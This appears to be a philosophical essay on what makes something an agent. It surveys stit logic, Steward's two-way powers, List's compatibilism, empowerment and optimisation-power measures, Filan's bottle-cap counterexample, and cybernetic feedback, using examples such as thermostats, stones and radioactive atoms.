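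Their own definition requires an agent to have a model of its surroundings, but the model can be very simple, since any sorting of incoming information into categories will do. More complex agents keep a record of their own past responses, construct situations that have never occurred, or have several internal models that affect one another. Every agent needs internal structure, because something without parts or distinct properties has nothing to sort with.

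This requirement should exclude elementary particles, but an electron meets it by having two properties, so Barzegar and colleagues had to concede that case. They also let whether something counts as an agent depend on the theory in use. For example, an atom can be an agent when a physicist treats it as a structure of particles, but not when she treats it as a single thing.

A stone may qualify more easily than an electron. Suppose it rolls down a rocky slope, where hard blows chip it and soft ones don't. The chips sort its collisions into two classes, and because a chipped stone rolls differently, this record of earlier collisions affects later ones. Barzegar and colleagues could reply that the chips aren't there *for* anything, whereas an agent's model is "geared towards" later interaction. That distinction is reasonable, but their definition gives them little basis for it. They want only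 a minimal notion of normativity, which is satisfied if the system uses stored information when it next interacts. They would need an account of what the model is for to explain why rolling on a chipped side isn't using information.

*Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* sets conditions for agency that an electron can't meet. An agent must build a model of its world, use the model to compare alternative actions, and reliably perform the best one. To compare actions, it needs a copy of the model for each. A purely quantum system can't make these copies, because no quantum operation copies an arbitrary unknown state. If a device copies the states |0⟩ and |1⟩, it turns a weighted combination of them, α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, into α|00⟩ + β|11⟩. This is one joint state of two systems, not two separate copies. Even with unlimited ready-made copies, no quantum operation could reliably perform whichever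 action did better in the comparison.

These conditions exclude the stone as well, and they don't require an open future. The paper allows an agent to select its action deterministically and rules out only entirely random selection. But the conditions describe deliberation, so they also exclude the thermostat and probably the bacterium.

### Seeing to it that

Logicians have described choice among open futures in more detail than anyone else. They study the phrase "sees to it that", shortened to *stit*. In *Backwards and Forwards in the Modal Logic of Agency* (1991), Nuel Belnap traces the idea to Anselm of Canterbury, who around 1100 analysed doing as making something so or not so. Brian Chellas gave the first such logic with an explicit semantics in 1969. Belnap, Michael Perloff and Ming Xu developed the theory at length in *Facing the Future* (2001).

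In this logic, the world is a tree of moments that branches towards the future but not towards the past. A *history* is one complete path through the tree. At each moment an agent has one or more choices, and each choice is a set of histories. The choices form a *partition*, which means that every history through that moment belongs to exactly one of them. By choosing, the agent confines the world to one set of histories, but she doesn't control which of them will follow. *Neighbourhood semantics and axioms for strategic fragment of classical stit logic* (2022) describes agency as the ability to restrict the possible histories in this way, which is close to the influence definition.

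Suppose that a farmer is standing at a sluice gate one evening. She can open the gate or leave it shut, and the rain that night may be heavy or light. There are four histories:

| History | Gate | Rain | Meadow |
|---|---|---|---|
| *h*₁ | open | heavy | dry |
| *h*₂ | open | light | dry |
| *h*₃ | shut | heavy | flooded |
| *h*₄ | shut | light | dry |

The farmer's choices are {*h*₁, *h*₂} and {*h*₃, *h*₄}. Under the simplest operator, named after Chellas, an agent sees to it that *A* if *A* holds in every history in her actual choice. If the farmer opens the gate, the meadow stays dry in both remaining histories, so she sees to it that the meadow stays dry. If she leaves the gate shut and the rain is light, the meadow also stays dry, but only by luck. She hasn't seen to it, because her choice left *h*₃ possible.

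Chellas's operator gives agents credit for too much. The sun rises in all four histories, so whatever the farmer does, she sees to it that the sun rises. *Deliberative* stit, which Belnap credits to John Horty and, earlier, to Franz von Kutschera, avoids this by adding a condition. In the notation of *Restricted Interpolation and Lack Thereof in Stit Logic* (2018), the definition is

[*d*:*j*]*A* := [*j*]*A* ∧ ¬□*A*.

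Here [*j*]*A* means that agent *j* sees to it that *A* in Chellas's sense, and □*A* means that *A* is inevitable because it holds in every history through the moment. As *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (2020) explains the idea, an agent truly does something only if it also has the choice of not doing it. The farmer therefore no longer counts as seeing to it that the sun rises. Belnap gives a less obvious example, in which someone sees to the bandaging of an injured man but not to his being injured. The bandaging of an injured man implies that he is injured, but nobody's choice about the bandage could have changed that.

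Stit logic is stricter than the influence definition. If the farmer leaves the gate shut and the meadow floods, she has made a flood more likely than if she had opened the gate. But she hasn't seen to it that the meadow floods, because the same choice contains *h*₄, where it stays dry. She could have seen to it that the meadow stays dry, but in both *h*₃ and *h*₄ she doesn't. She therefore sees to it that she doesn't see to it that the meadow stays dry, which is how stit logicians analyse *refraining*. This analysis also fits the guard who lets a visitor through the gate, and it distinguishes letting a flood happen from bringing one about.

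The farmer is an agent in this example only because the example lists her as one. *Alternative axiomatics and complexity of deliberative STIT theories* (2007) starts with a tree of moments, then adds a set of agents and a function that gives each agent its choices at each moment. Where the tree branches without anyone choosing, Belnap speaks of possibilities for Nature. But the tree's shape doesn't distinguish these branchings from the ones that come from an agent's choice.

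Suppose we add the weather to the list of agents. Its choices are heavy rain, {*h*₁, *h*₃}, and light rain, {*h*₂, *h*₄}. Every combination of the agents' choices must leave at least one history. These choices meet that condition, since an open gate and heavy rain leave *h*₁, and each other combination also leaves one history. When the rain is light, the meadow stays dry in both *h*₂ and *h*₄, and this wasn't inevitable, so the weather sees to it that the meadow stays dry. We could also add a stone that might or might not roll into the stream.

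Belnap sets aside the sense of "action" that people use for what programs and starter motors do. He allows that an agent may have only one choice at a given moment, as people do when they are asleep. Wolfl's review of the 2001 book *Facing the Future*, which has the same title, quotes the book's authors as saying that their subject is "the causal structure of agency and action". They assume that we already know which things are agents and describe what it takes for a result to be an agent's doing.

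### Settling what was open

In *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012), Helen Steward argues that to act is to *settle* something. For example, a woman who raises her hand at an auction settles whether she bids. Steward thinks the woman can settle this only if it was open until then. If determinism is true, the state of the world long before her birth, together with the laws of nature, already fixed whether she would bid. Other philosophers argue that determinism threatens free will or moral responsibility, but Steward concludes that a deterministic world would contain no agents or actions at all.

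Many animals can settle things, because moving one's body can do so without deliberation. According to Philosophy Now, Steward includes even insects and spiders. Frankfurt's spider could therefore be an agent on her view too, as long as it moves its own legs.

The power to settle something is a *two-way power*. Alvarez (2013), in *Agency and Two-way Powers*, uses this idea to characterise human agency. A one-way power always operates when its conditions are in place, whereas a two-way power may or may not operate in the same conditions. In Alvarez's words, quoted in the University of Oxford's *The Mereology of Potentiality* (2019), this "depends on the thing whose power it is". The requirement resembles Reid's, which Alvarez and Hyman rejected for powers in general. She can hold both views because a special account of human agency still allows acid to be an agent of a simpler kind.

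The Philosophers' Magazine's *Do Animals Have Free Will?* is stricter and counts only things with two-way powers as agents, which excludes plants and everything inanimate. It illustrates this with the rusting of iron, which Alvarez and Hyman had used as an everyday example of agency. Oxygen and water can't avoid rusting iron when the three are put together, so they aren't true agents.

Kim Frost has posed a dilemma for anyone who believes in two-way powers, such as a bidder's power to raise her arm or keep it still at an auction. As *Agency as a Two-Way Power* (Steward, 2020) explains, the dilemma starts from the principle that we tell powers apart by what they are powers to do. If one description, such as "responding to the auctioneer", covers both raising the arm and keeping it still, then the bidder has a one-way power to do that one thing. If no description covers both, she seems to have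 two one-way powers. Steward replies that the principle may need to be dropped or heavily amended. Frost's own solution is that a distinctive form of reasoning explains both exercises of the power. That works for a bidder, but it is less helpful to Steward, who wants to attribute two-way powers to spiders as well.

### The decaying atom

A radioactive atom is a harder case for openness than rust. On the usual understanding of quantum mechanics, nothing that has happened so far determines whether it will decay in the next hour, and nothing outside the atom has to trigger the decay. So in one sense, whether the atom's power to decay operates depends on the atom. The decay could also have a large effect if a Geiger counter connected it to a bomb. If an open future and a large effect were enough for agency, the atom would be an agent.

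Steward can answer that she requires much more than openness. Barzegar and colleagues list four conditions from her 2009 work on animal agency. An agent can move all or part of something we would call its body, has some form of subjectivity, has at least rudimentary intentional states, and controls some of its body's movements. The atom has no subjectivity or intentional states, and it doesn't control when it decays.

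This reply rules out the atom as an agent without relying on openness. The same four conditions would rule out the atom, the stone and the thermostat even in a deterministic world. They also make the bacterium a hard case, because showing that it swims towards food is easier than showing that it has any form of subjectivity. If the conditions do all this without openness, Steward still has to show that agents also need openness. Henry Potter and the geneticist Kevin Mitchell also treat indeterminacy at the lowest physical level as only one condition among several.

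Chance doesn't obviously help anyone to act. Suppose someone puts a radioactive atom in the brain of the woman at the auction, and wires it so that her arm goes up if the atom decays within a minute and stays down otherwise. Nothing before that minute fixes whether her arm will go up, but she has less control over it than she had before the operation. Steward can say that the atom, not the woman, settles whether her arm goes up. That seems right, but it means that an open future counts towards agency only when the agent controls which alternative happens. We therefore need an account of that control, and the account may not depend on whether the underlying physics is deterministic.

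### Open to a person, closed to a physicist

*Compatibilists* think that free agency and determinism can both be real. On one traditional version, "she could have kept her hand down" means that she would have kept it down if she had wanted to. Christian List defends another version in *Why Free Will Is Real* (2019). He argues that people have genuine alternatives even if physics is deterministic, because those alternatives exist at the level of agents, not particles.

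Suppose that only two histories are possible in the auction room. One passes through the complete physical states 1, 3 and 5, and the other through 2, 4 and 6. Each physical state can lead to only one other, so the physics is deterministic. A psychologist uses a coarser description, in which states 1 and 2 are both "the woman is listening", states 3 and 4 are both "she is considering the price", state 5 is "she bids" and state 6 is "she keeps still". In this description, the two histories are the same for the first two moments and then diverge.

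More formally, a function σ maps each physical state *s* to the agent-level state σ(*s*) that it realises. Since many physical states can realise the same agent-level state, histories that never branch in physics can branch at the level of agents. Rovelli's equations have the same structure, and he too holds that our sense of an open future is accurate about the large-scale world. But he traces this openness to the physical links we ignore, whereas List argues that it is a real feature of the agents' level, because our best explanations of what people do treat them as choosing among options. List thinks that asking whether the woman could have kept still, given the exact state of every particle in the room, mixes two levels of description.

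Steward could object that the woman really started in state 1 or in state 2. If it was state 1, she was going to bid before she even considered the price, and a coarser description doesn't change that. A compatibilist can answer that state 1 leads to state 5 *through* her considering the price, so her thinking is part of how the matter gets settled. They disagree about whether settling something requires being its ultimate source. Ordinary usage supports the compatibilist, since people settle bills, bets and arguments without being the ultimate source of anything. Steward can still say that the kind of settling she cares about is more demanding than the everyday kind.

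List's kind of openness doesn't single out agents either. A spun coin can land heads or tails from the same large-scale starting point, even if its exact motion fixes the result. A boulder balanced on a ridge can roll into either of two valleys, but nobody thinks it has options. List agrees, because for him free will requires intentional agency and control over one's actions as well as alternative possibilities. His test for intentional agency is whether we need beliefs and goals to explain what something does. We don't need them for the boulder, because its weight, the shape of the ridge and the wind explain where it rolls.

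## Can influence over the future be measured, and does the measure pick out agents?

A boulder balanced on a ridge has two possible futures but no control over which one happens. Some researchers in artificial life and artificial intelligence measure control in bits. If the measure were zero for stones and above zero for agents, it would give the influence definition the precision it lacks. The two best-known measures are empowerment, which depends on how many different futures a system could reliably bring about, and optimisation power, which depends on how rare the outcome it reached is among all the outcomes that might have occurred.

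### Actions as messages

In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv were looking for a goal that any adaptive system could pursue in any situation, not a definition of agency. They noticed that a bacterium does better with more sugar around it, a chimpanzee with higher status and a person with more money, and that each of these advantages brings more options. Othello players had similarly learned to seek positions that gave them more possible moves.

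Counting the available actions isn't enough, because two actions can have the same result, and one action can have different results on different occasions. Klyubin and his co-authors therefore used information theory, the mathematics of communication. They treat an action as a message that the agent sends into the world, and what the agent later senses as the message received.

*Mutual information* is the average number of bits that the received message provides about the one sent. Suppose a woman presses one of two buttons, and a red or a green lamp lights up in the next room. If each button always lights its own lamp and she presses both equally often, the lamp provides 1 bit about which button she pressed. If the lamps light up at random, it provides none. It also provides none if she always presses the same button, since anyone who knows her habits already knows what she pressed.

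Mutual information thus depends on the woman's habits as well as on the wiring. *Channel capacity* depends only on the wiring, because it is the highest mutual information that any habit of pressing could achieve. Empowerment is the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to its later sensations:

*E* = max *I*(*A*; *S*′), taken over all possible *p*(*a*).

Here *A* is a sequence of *n* actions, *S*′ is the state of the agent's sensor *n* steps later, *I* is their mutual information and *p*(*a*) is the probability of choosing each sequence. If every sequence has one definite result, *E* is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results. Noise lowers *E*. If each button lights the wrong lamp one time in ten, *E* drops from 1 bit to about 0.53.

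### A walk on a grid

A walker on a large square grid can see which cell she is in. At each step she can stay put or move one cell north, south, east or west, the same five actions the agent had in one of the experiments by Klyubin and colleagues. Away from the walls, one step can take her to 5 cells. Two steps allow 25 sequences of actions, but these lead to only 13 cells because many sequences end in the same place. In a corner, two of the four moves run into a wall and leave her where she is.

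| Position | Steps | Sequences | Cells she can reach | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open grid | 1 | 5 | 5 | log₂5 ≈ 2.32 bits |
| Open grid | 2 | 25 | 13 | log₂13 ≈ 3.70 bits |
| Corner | 1 | 5 | 3 | log₂3 ≈ 1.58 bits |
| Corner | 2 | 25 | 6 | log₂6 ≈ 2.58 bits |

The second row shows the effect of taking the maximum. Five of the 25 sequences bring her back to where she started, but only one takes her two cells due north. If she chose all 25 equally often, the mutual information would be about 3.54 bits. To get 3.70, she would have to choose the sequences with rare endings more often, so that all 13 cells were equally likely. Real walkers don't do this, and *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) describes the maximising choice as a device for scoring a state, not as a prediction of behaviour.

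Unlike a measure of effect size, empowerment ranks a bacterium above the asteroid. The asteroid could do only one thing, so it scores 0 bits, while a bacterium that can either keep swimming or change direction scores higher.

The original measure also leaves out some influence, because it counts only effects that the agent can sense. A woman who posts a letter and never hears of it again may change the recipient's life without adding anything to her own empowerment. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) gives a similar example of a robot pushing a box whose position it can't sense. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) deliberately restrict the measure in *Keep Your Options Open*, where they describe it as "the options available and visible to the organism", and an organism can't be guided by effects it never notices. Tsiokos instead measures the effect on a variable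 outside the agent, which is closer to the influence definition.

### Who sets the switch?

Suppose a room will be warm in an hour if its heater is switched on, and cold if it is switched off. The capacity from the switch to the room is 1 bit. Capacity depends only on how the room responds to the switch, so it is the same whether a person, a thermostat, a timer or a cat brushing against the switch sets it.

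Klyubin and colleagues start with a loop in which an agent's sensations affect its actions and its actions affect its later sensations. To define empowerment, they cut the link from sensation to action and imagine an agent with "free will" that can perform any sequence of actions, whatever state it is in. Salge, Glackin and Polani add in *Empowerment – an Introduction* (2013) that even an agent that acts to increase its empowerment calculates the maximum only to work out what it could do, and doesn't choose its actions in the way that achieves it.

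Cutting the link does no harm when comparing positions on a grid, but in a definition of agency it removes the part that matters most. A thermostat sets the switch according to the temperature, and a timer sets it regardless of the temperature. They differ only in the link from temperature to switch, which the calculation cuts. Empowerment therefore measures how much control an interface allows, but not whether anything is exercising that control.

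An agent could instead be defined as something that *seeks* empowerment. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) quotes the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster's personal maxim, "I shall act always so as to increase the total number of choices". In *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, Kapelko (2026) combines a drive for empowerment with curiosity in a definition of agency, which he admits has "rather weak formal grounds". But people often give up options on purpose. Someone who signs a thirty-year lease is clearly acting as an agent, even though signing leaves them with fewer choices.

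### Which variable is the action?

To calculate empowerment, someone must first choose which variable counts as the action, and the value depends on that choice. The stone in the stream seems to have no action, which would give it 0 bits. But if we treat whether the stone is in the stream as the action and whether the meadow floods as the result, the invented probabilities used earlier (0.60 with the stone and 0.01 without it) give a capacity of about 0.37 bits.

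We can't use the measure to decide which set-up is right, because we have to know what counts as an action before we can apply it. The measure is therefore circular in the same way as the influence definition, which relies on the word "does".

In a single-author preprint, Tsiokos uses small simulated worlds to check for two kinds of false positive. In the first test, a system passes through various states but has only one action. The system scores 0 bits over one, two and three steps. This result was certain in advance because a channel with only one possible input can't carry information, so it tests the program more than the theory.

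The second, more instructive test uses the outside schedule mentioned earlier. The system's own actions have no effect, so its empowerment is 0 bits, but the modeller will get 1 bit if she mistakes the schedule for the system's choice. An experiment on the schedule wouldn't expose the error, because changing the schedule by hand would change what happens next. She would be right about the causal link but wrong about whose action it is, and calculating the capacity wouldn't reveal this error. The preprint lists this among its limitations, since it assumes the boundary between system and surroundings instead of discovering it.

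Tsiokos responds that an agent must have control and also be able to keep itself going on a limited budget. In one of the simulated worlds, an agent moves around a ring, suffers random damage and spends part of its budget on repairs. When Tsiokos removed the repairs but left the other demands on the budget in place, there was no longer any state from which the agent could be sure of staying viable. The heater switch has 1 bit of control, so the control requirement alone would not rule it out, but the self-maintenance requirement would, because the switch does nothing to maintain itself.

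### What a system could do and what it will do

The measure could be revised to reflect what a system is disposed to do. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, distinguish three versions. *Objective empowerment* uses the real probabilities of an action's results, and *subjective empowerment* uses the probabilities the agent believes in. A prisoner who wrongly thinks her cell door is unlocked has 1 bit of subjective empowerment over whether she gets out, but no objective empowerment. *True empowerment* would be what the agent can actually do, given its mistakes and preferences, but Wilson and colleagues have no working definition of it.

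They also distinguish *potential* from *actual* empowerment, using an example from Polani. A footballer with the ball has great potential empowerment over where it goes next. But in front of an open goal, her wish to score leaves her only one option, so her actual empowerment is smaller.

Their main demonstration is a simulated maze. The agent can go left, go right or look at a cue. One side, chosen at random, has cheese and the other has an electric shock, and the cue reveals which is which. Once the agent goes left or right, it has to stay there and keeps getting whatever it found.

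At the start, left and right each offer an even chance of cheese or shock, so the agent can't tell their results apart. It effectively has two options, looking at the cue or gambling, and its subjective potential empowerment is log₂2 = 1 bit. Once it has seen the cue, all three actions have different expected results, and its empowerment rises to log₂3 ≈ 1.585 bits. If it gambles instead, every later action has the same result, and its empowerment falls to 0. Wilson and colleagues conclude that learning about the world increases control over it, and the example illustrates this. They also treat the three values as intermediate, high and low degrees of agency.

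That second conclusion is much less convincing. It implies that an agent that reads the cue and walks to the cheese loses its agency on getting what it wanted. It seems more natural to say that the agent has used up its options. The prisoner acts when she throws herself at the door, even though she has no objective empowerment over whether she gets out. A score above zero therefore isn't necessary for acting on a given occasion, and the heater switch shows that it isn't sufficient for being an agent.

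The figures also depend on how finely we describe the agent's observations. In a standard software version of the maze, the agent observes its position as well as the cheese or the shock. Left and right look different from the start, so empowerment is at its maximum before the agent has learned anything. Wilson and colleagues point this out, and had to build a simpler maze to show empowerment increasing. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes the choice of description explicit by adding a "sensor" to the formula that selects which parts of the future count.

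Actual empowerment doesn't solve the problem of the switch either. An agent that loves cheese will always look at the cue and then go to the cheese, so Wilson and colleagues calculate that its actual empowerment is always 0. Potential empowerment counts actions a system would never select, while actual empowerment is 0 for a system whose preferences settle what it does. Similarly, in Rovelli's branching histories, a choice that the chooser's reasons fully explained did not count as branching.

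### Choice, effect and asymmetry

In *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*, Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues (2026) look at how a system actually behaves and set three conditions. Let *S* be the state the system acts on, *A* its action and *S*′ the state that follows. *H* is information-theoretic entropy, the average uncertainty about a variable in bits, and a vertical bar means "given".

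- Choice: *H*(*A* | *S*) > 0, so the state doesn't completely fix the action.
- Effect: *I*(*A*; *S*′ | *S*) > 0, so the action tells us something about what follows that the state didn't.
- Predictive asymmetry: Δ*H* ≠ 0, where Δ*H* = *H*(*S*′ | *S*, *A*) − *H*(*S*, *A* | *S*′). The first term is the uncertainty in predicting the result from the state and action, and the second is the uncertainty in working back from the result to the state and action.

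Hafez and colleagues tested the asymmetry on a double pendulum, a chaotic system in which one pendulum hangs from another. Δ*H* stayed close to zero in 600 simulations. It averaged −0.56 for a trained program controlling a simulated running robot. They take this as a sign of agency that distinguishes the robot from ordinary physics.

The third condition adds very little, as a short derivation from their definitions shows. Each term of Δ*H* is the joint uncertainty about all three variables minus the uncertainty about whatever is given, so the joint part cancels:

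Δ*H* = *H*(*S*′) − *H*(*S*, *A*) = *H*(*S*′) − *H*(*S*) − *H*(*A* | *S*).

When a robot runs steadily, its states are about as varied at one moment as at the next, so *H*(*S*′) and *H*(*S*) are nearly equal. Therefore Δ*H* ≈ −*H*(*A* | *S*), the negative of the quantity in the choice condition. The pendulum has no action variable, so its Δ*H* must be near zero whether or not its motion is chaotic. The experiment therefore shows that the robot's actions vary in ways its state doesn't determine, which we already knew from the choice condition.

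A system can meet the choice condition just by behaving randomly. A working thermostat fails the condition because the temperature and the set point determine its output. If its relay becomes faulty and sometimes flips at random, the thermostat meets all three conditions, and repairing it would stop it from being an agent. The radioactive atom wired to a bomb also meets them, if we call its decay an action. Hafez and colleagues credit language models with choice because the models pick their words partly at random. By that reasoning, a model set to always pick the most likely word would no longer be an agent, even if it gave much the same answers.

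### How small a target?

Neither empowerment nor these three conditions refer to a system's goals. Tsiokos concedes that an aimless system can have high empowerment, while a strongly goal-directed one can have little. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, proposed the second measure, which starts from goals.

The calculation needs a ranking of the possible outcomes from worst to best, and a way of measuring how large a share of the outcomes any group of them makes up. Optimisation power is then

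log₂(1 / share of outcomes at least as good as the one reached).

Suppose a stage has ten lights, each on or off, giving 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible settings. A technician wants them all on and succeeds. Only one setting in 1,024 is that good, so she scores 10 bits. If she had been content with at least nine lights on, 11 settings would have been good enough, and getting exactly nine on would have scored about 6.5 bits.

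The measure depends on the outcome that occurred, so options that a system never uses add nothing to its score. Being predictable doesn't lower the score either, so a technician who reliably gets all ten lights on scores 10 bits every time. In this respect, the measure does better than actual empowerment.

But the score depends on the ranking, and any outcome scores high under some ranking. Thirty tosses of a fair coin produce a string of heads and tails, and a mind that wanted exactly that string would have scored 30 bits. *Measuring Optimization Power* answers that we should attribute a preference only if doing so shortens our overall description of what happens, including the description of the preference itself. A preference invented after the tosses takes as long to state as the string, so attributing it doesn't shorten the description.

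Yudkowsky also requires that no better description make talk of preferences unnecessary. If a coin always comes up heads, we can say so without adding that it prefers heads. Talk of preferences is useful when we can predict where something will end up but not how it will get there. For example, someone who keeps closing doors around the house may not know which way the cat will go, but can still predict that it will be at its bowl by six.

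Without this requirement, a thrown stone would count as an optimiser. One commenter on the post asked whether the principle of least action counts as infinitely intelligent. In the simplest cases, this principle of mechanics says that a thrown stone follows the path on which a quantity called "action" is smallest. If we rank all conceivable paths by that quantity, the stone takes the best of infinitely many, so the measure gives it unlimited optimisation power. Only the description test excludes it, because the laws of motion predict its path without reference to a preference.

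Other comments show how much the score depends on circumstances. A fool who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account can then achieve far more than Einstein, though he is no cleverer than before. An AI whose only goal is that a certain coin doesn't land heads can score only about 1 bit, roughly the same as a child who turns the coin tails up, even if the AI vaporises the coin and then searches the universe to make sure.

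### The bottle cap

The best-known counterexample comes from *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018) by Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher. Filan considers definitions on which a system optimises something to the extent that there is much more of it than there would be if the system didn't exist or did something random. A cap on a bottle of water meets this condition, because the water would probably evaporate or spill if the cap were missing or had a hole in it. But the cap is a rigid object that somebody made to keep the water in, and it isn't trying to do that itself. Filan gives much of the credit for the example to Abram Demski.

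Yudkowsky can exclude the cap in the same way as the coin, because "a rigid object of this shape" describes it more simply than any preference does. Filan accepts this but isn't happy with it. He wants to be able to tell from a program's code whether it contains an optimiser, so that nobody has to run a dangerous one to find out. But if we have the code, we can predict the program mechanically, so it would no longer count as an optimiser on Yudkowsky's test.

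This way out doesn't work for his second example, because a liver has no simple description. If Filan's liver stopped working or behaved very differently, he would die and earn nothing, so the liver makes his bank balance far higher than it would otherwise be. It is also hard to think of anything his liver could do to raise the balance much further. But his liver isn't optimising his bank balance. It breaks down toxins and makes proteins, which helps keep him alive to earn money.

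People who replied to the post proposed several repairs. One was to say that the cap and the liver come from optimisers, the cap from a designer and the liver from evolution. This explains why the cap is so good at its job, but Filan thinks it still links the liver to the wrong goal, since evolution didn't select livers for their effect on anyone's bank balance either. Another proposal was to count how many different environments, even hostile ones, a system can succeed in. An ordinary cap stays on the bottle only in a narrow range of conditions, while a superintelligent cap with its own manufacturing arms would find a way to stay on whatever anyone tried.

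A third reply defined an optimiser by how it works. An optimiser must sense the state of a system, have at least two ways of affecting that system, and connect its sensing to its actions so that some quantity tends to increase. The cap senses nothing and can do only one thing. The liver senses the blood but not the bank balance, so it can regulate only the blood. This definition includes the link from sensation to action that the definition of empowerment leaves out.

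Filan thinks a good definition must refer to a system's internal workings. He points to gradient ascent, a procedure that repeatedly takes a small step in whichever direction improves a score. We can tell that it is optimising by reading its instructions, before seeing any results. In a later review of his post, he wrote that he still knew of no general definition of this kind.

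## Is it enough to respond selectively to the world?

One reply to Filan's bottle cap example required an optimiser to sense something, have at least two ways of affecting it, and connect the sensing to the acting. A thermostat meets these requirements with a few cheap parts, while a stone meets none of them. The thermostat is capable of *selective response*, meaning its output varies with its input in a way that tends to bring about or keep a particular condition. A definition that required selective response as well as influence would exclude the stone without bringing in minds or open futures, but it would also make every thermostat an agent.

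### One cycle of the heating

A simple thermostat contains a strip of two metals. The metals expand by different amounts as they warm, so the strip bends with the temperature. Suppose the strip closes an electrical contact at 19 degrees and opens it at 21.

1. The room loses heat through its walls and cools to 19 degrees.
2. The strip bends until it closes the contact.
3. Current flows and the heater comes on.
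4. The heater warms the air in the room, including the air around the strip.
5. At 21 degrees the strip has bent back far enough to open the contact. The heater goes off and the room starts to cool again.

Step 4 makes this a case of *feedback*, in which the effects of a system's output return as input and correct its next output. A timer that runs the heater from six until eight also warms the room, but the warmth doesn't affect the timer, so the room gets too hot on a mild evening.

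*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) calls this kind of feedback negative because signals from the goal restrain an output that would otherwise overshoot the goal. Positive feedback adds to the input and corrects nothing. Even negative feedback can go wrong if the corrections are too strong. A machine that follows a moving light may swing too far, get a stronger signal to turn back, swing too far the other way, and miss the light. The paper compares this with patients with a disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement. Such a patient seems normal at rest, but when she lifts a glass of water to her mouth, her hand swings more and more widely until the water spills.

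A stone's effects can return to it too. The water it holds back rises and pushes harder against it. But nothing in the stone adjusts to keep the water at a particular level, and a big enough flood will roll the stone away.

A system may maintain one condition when the benefit comes from another. If someone holds a candle under the thermostat, the heating stays off in a freezing room, because the device regulates the temperature of its own strip. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, discusses the philosopher Larry Wright's similar case of freshwater plankton that change depth over the course of a day. Wright says experiments with artificial lights can show that the plankton are keeping the light around them roughly constant. Okasha thinks the benefit to them is probably something that goes along with the light level, such as avoiding predators.

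### A ball in a bowl

A ball at the bottom of a bowl also returns after a push, rocking back and forth until it settles where it started, unless the push sends it over the rim. The force that brings it back depends on where the ball is and tends to restore one position. If that counts as selective response, the ball responds selectively too.

Alex Flint's essay *The Ground of Optimization* (2020) uses this pattern to define an optimising system as one that "moves predictably towards a small set of target configurations" from many starting points and despite disturbances. The thermostat, heater and room together fit this description, and so do the ball and the bowl. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, admire the proposal but point out that it leaves open which part of the system is the agent and which is its environment. Flint also suggests looking for systems that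 someone can redirect towards a new target. Turning the thermostat's dial redirects the heating, but tilting the bowl also redirects the ball. *Discovering Agents* objects more generally that a change to almost any part of a system will alter where it ends up, so it isn't clear how redirectability could identify the part that decides.

As Okasha explains, the philosopher Ernest Nagel held that goal-directed systems have two main features. *Plasticity* means a system can reach its goal by different routes and from different starting points, and *persistence* means internal adjustments keep it on course when something disturbs it. His example was how the body keeps the water content of the blood at about 90 per cent. Since a marble in a bowl seems to have something like both features, Nagel added a third requirement, "orthogonality", to rule out processes that follow from a simple physical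 law. Okasha calls this requirement "somewhat obscure".

The difference is clearer if we ask what someone could disconnect. In the heating system, only the contact and a wire connect the strip's temperature to the heater's state. If we cut the wire, the strip can be at any temperature with the heater on or off. In the bowl, gravity and the curve of the side fix the pull on the ball wherever it is, so there is no separate link to cut. This is also why the candle can make the thermostat's reading wrong, whereas the ball has no reading of its position that could be wrong.

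The distinction doesn't depend on electricity or complicated parts. *The Things We Do* describes the water clock of the ancient engineer Ktesibios, which needed a steady flow. Water runs out of a full container faster than out of a half-empty one, so he kept the level constant with a mechanism much like a modern toilet cistern's. In a cistern, the rising water lifts a float, which closes the inlet valve. If someone holds the float up by hand, the cistern stays empty. The cistern is nearly as simple as a ball in a bowl, but it senses the water level, while the ball doesn't sense anything.

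Energy also separates the two, though less reliably. The ball rolls back using only the energy of the push, whereas the heating has its own supply. Rosenblueth and colleagues call behaviour *active* if the object is the source of the energy in its output, and *passive* if that energy comes from the immediate input or stays outside the object throughout. By this rule the heating system is active, but the thermostat on the wall is passive, because it only controls energy that the heater releases. A soaring bird also counts as passive, which is an odd result for anyone looking for agents, since the bird is steering.

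### Purpose without a mind

According to Pickering in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the 1943 paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. Cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, took much of its programme from this paper. The paper classifies behaviour using only an object's inputs, its outputs and the relation between them.

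| Kind of behaviour | What puts a case there | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | The object doesn't supply the energy | A thrown object |
| Active, without purpose | The object isn't heading for any final condition | A clock |
| Purposeful, without feedback | No signals from the goal arrive once the movement starts | A snake striking at a frog |
| Purposeful, with feedback, not predictive | Signals from the goal correct the movement | An amoeba following a source |
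| Purposeful, with feedback, predictive | The movement aims at where the target will be | A cat running to intercept a mouse |

The classification ignores what an object is made of and whether it has a mind, so a target-seeking torpedo belongs with the amoeba and the cat. A gun doesn't, even though people use it for a purpose, because reaching a target isn't part of how a gun works.

The snake's strike is a problem for any view that makes feedback the essence of acting. The strike is too fast for signals from the snake's eyes to change it, so by Frankfurt's standard the snake isn't guiding it as it happens. Yet the strike seems as much the snake's doing as its slower movements are. The biologist Ernst Mayr drew a similar conclusion about goal-directed processes in general. According to Okasha, Mayr thought that feedback makes such processes more precise, but that their essential feature is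 an evolved programme that starts them.

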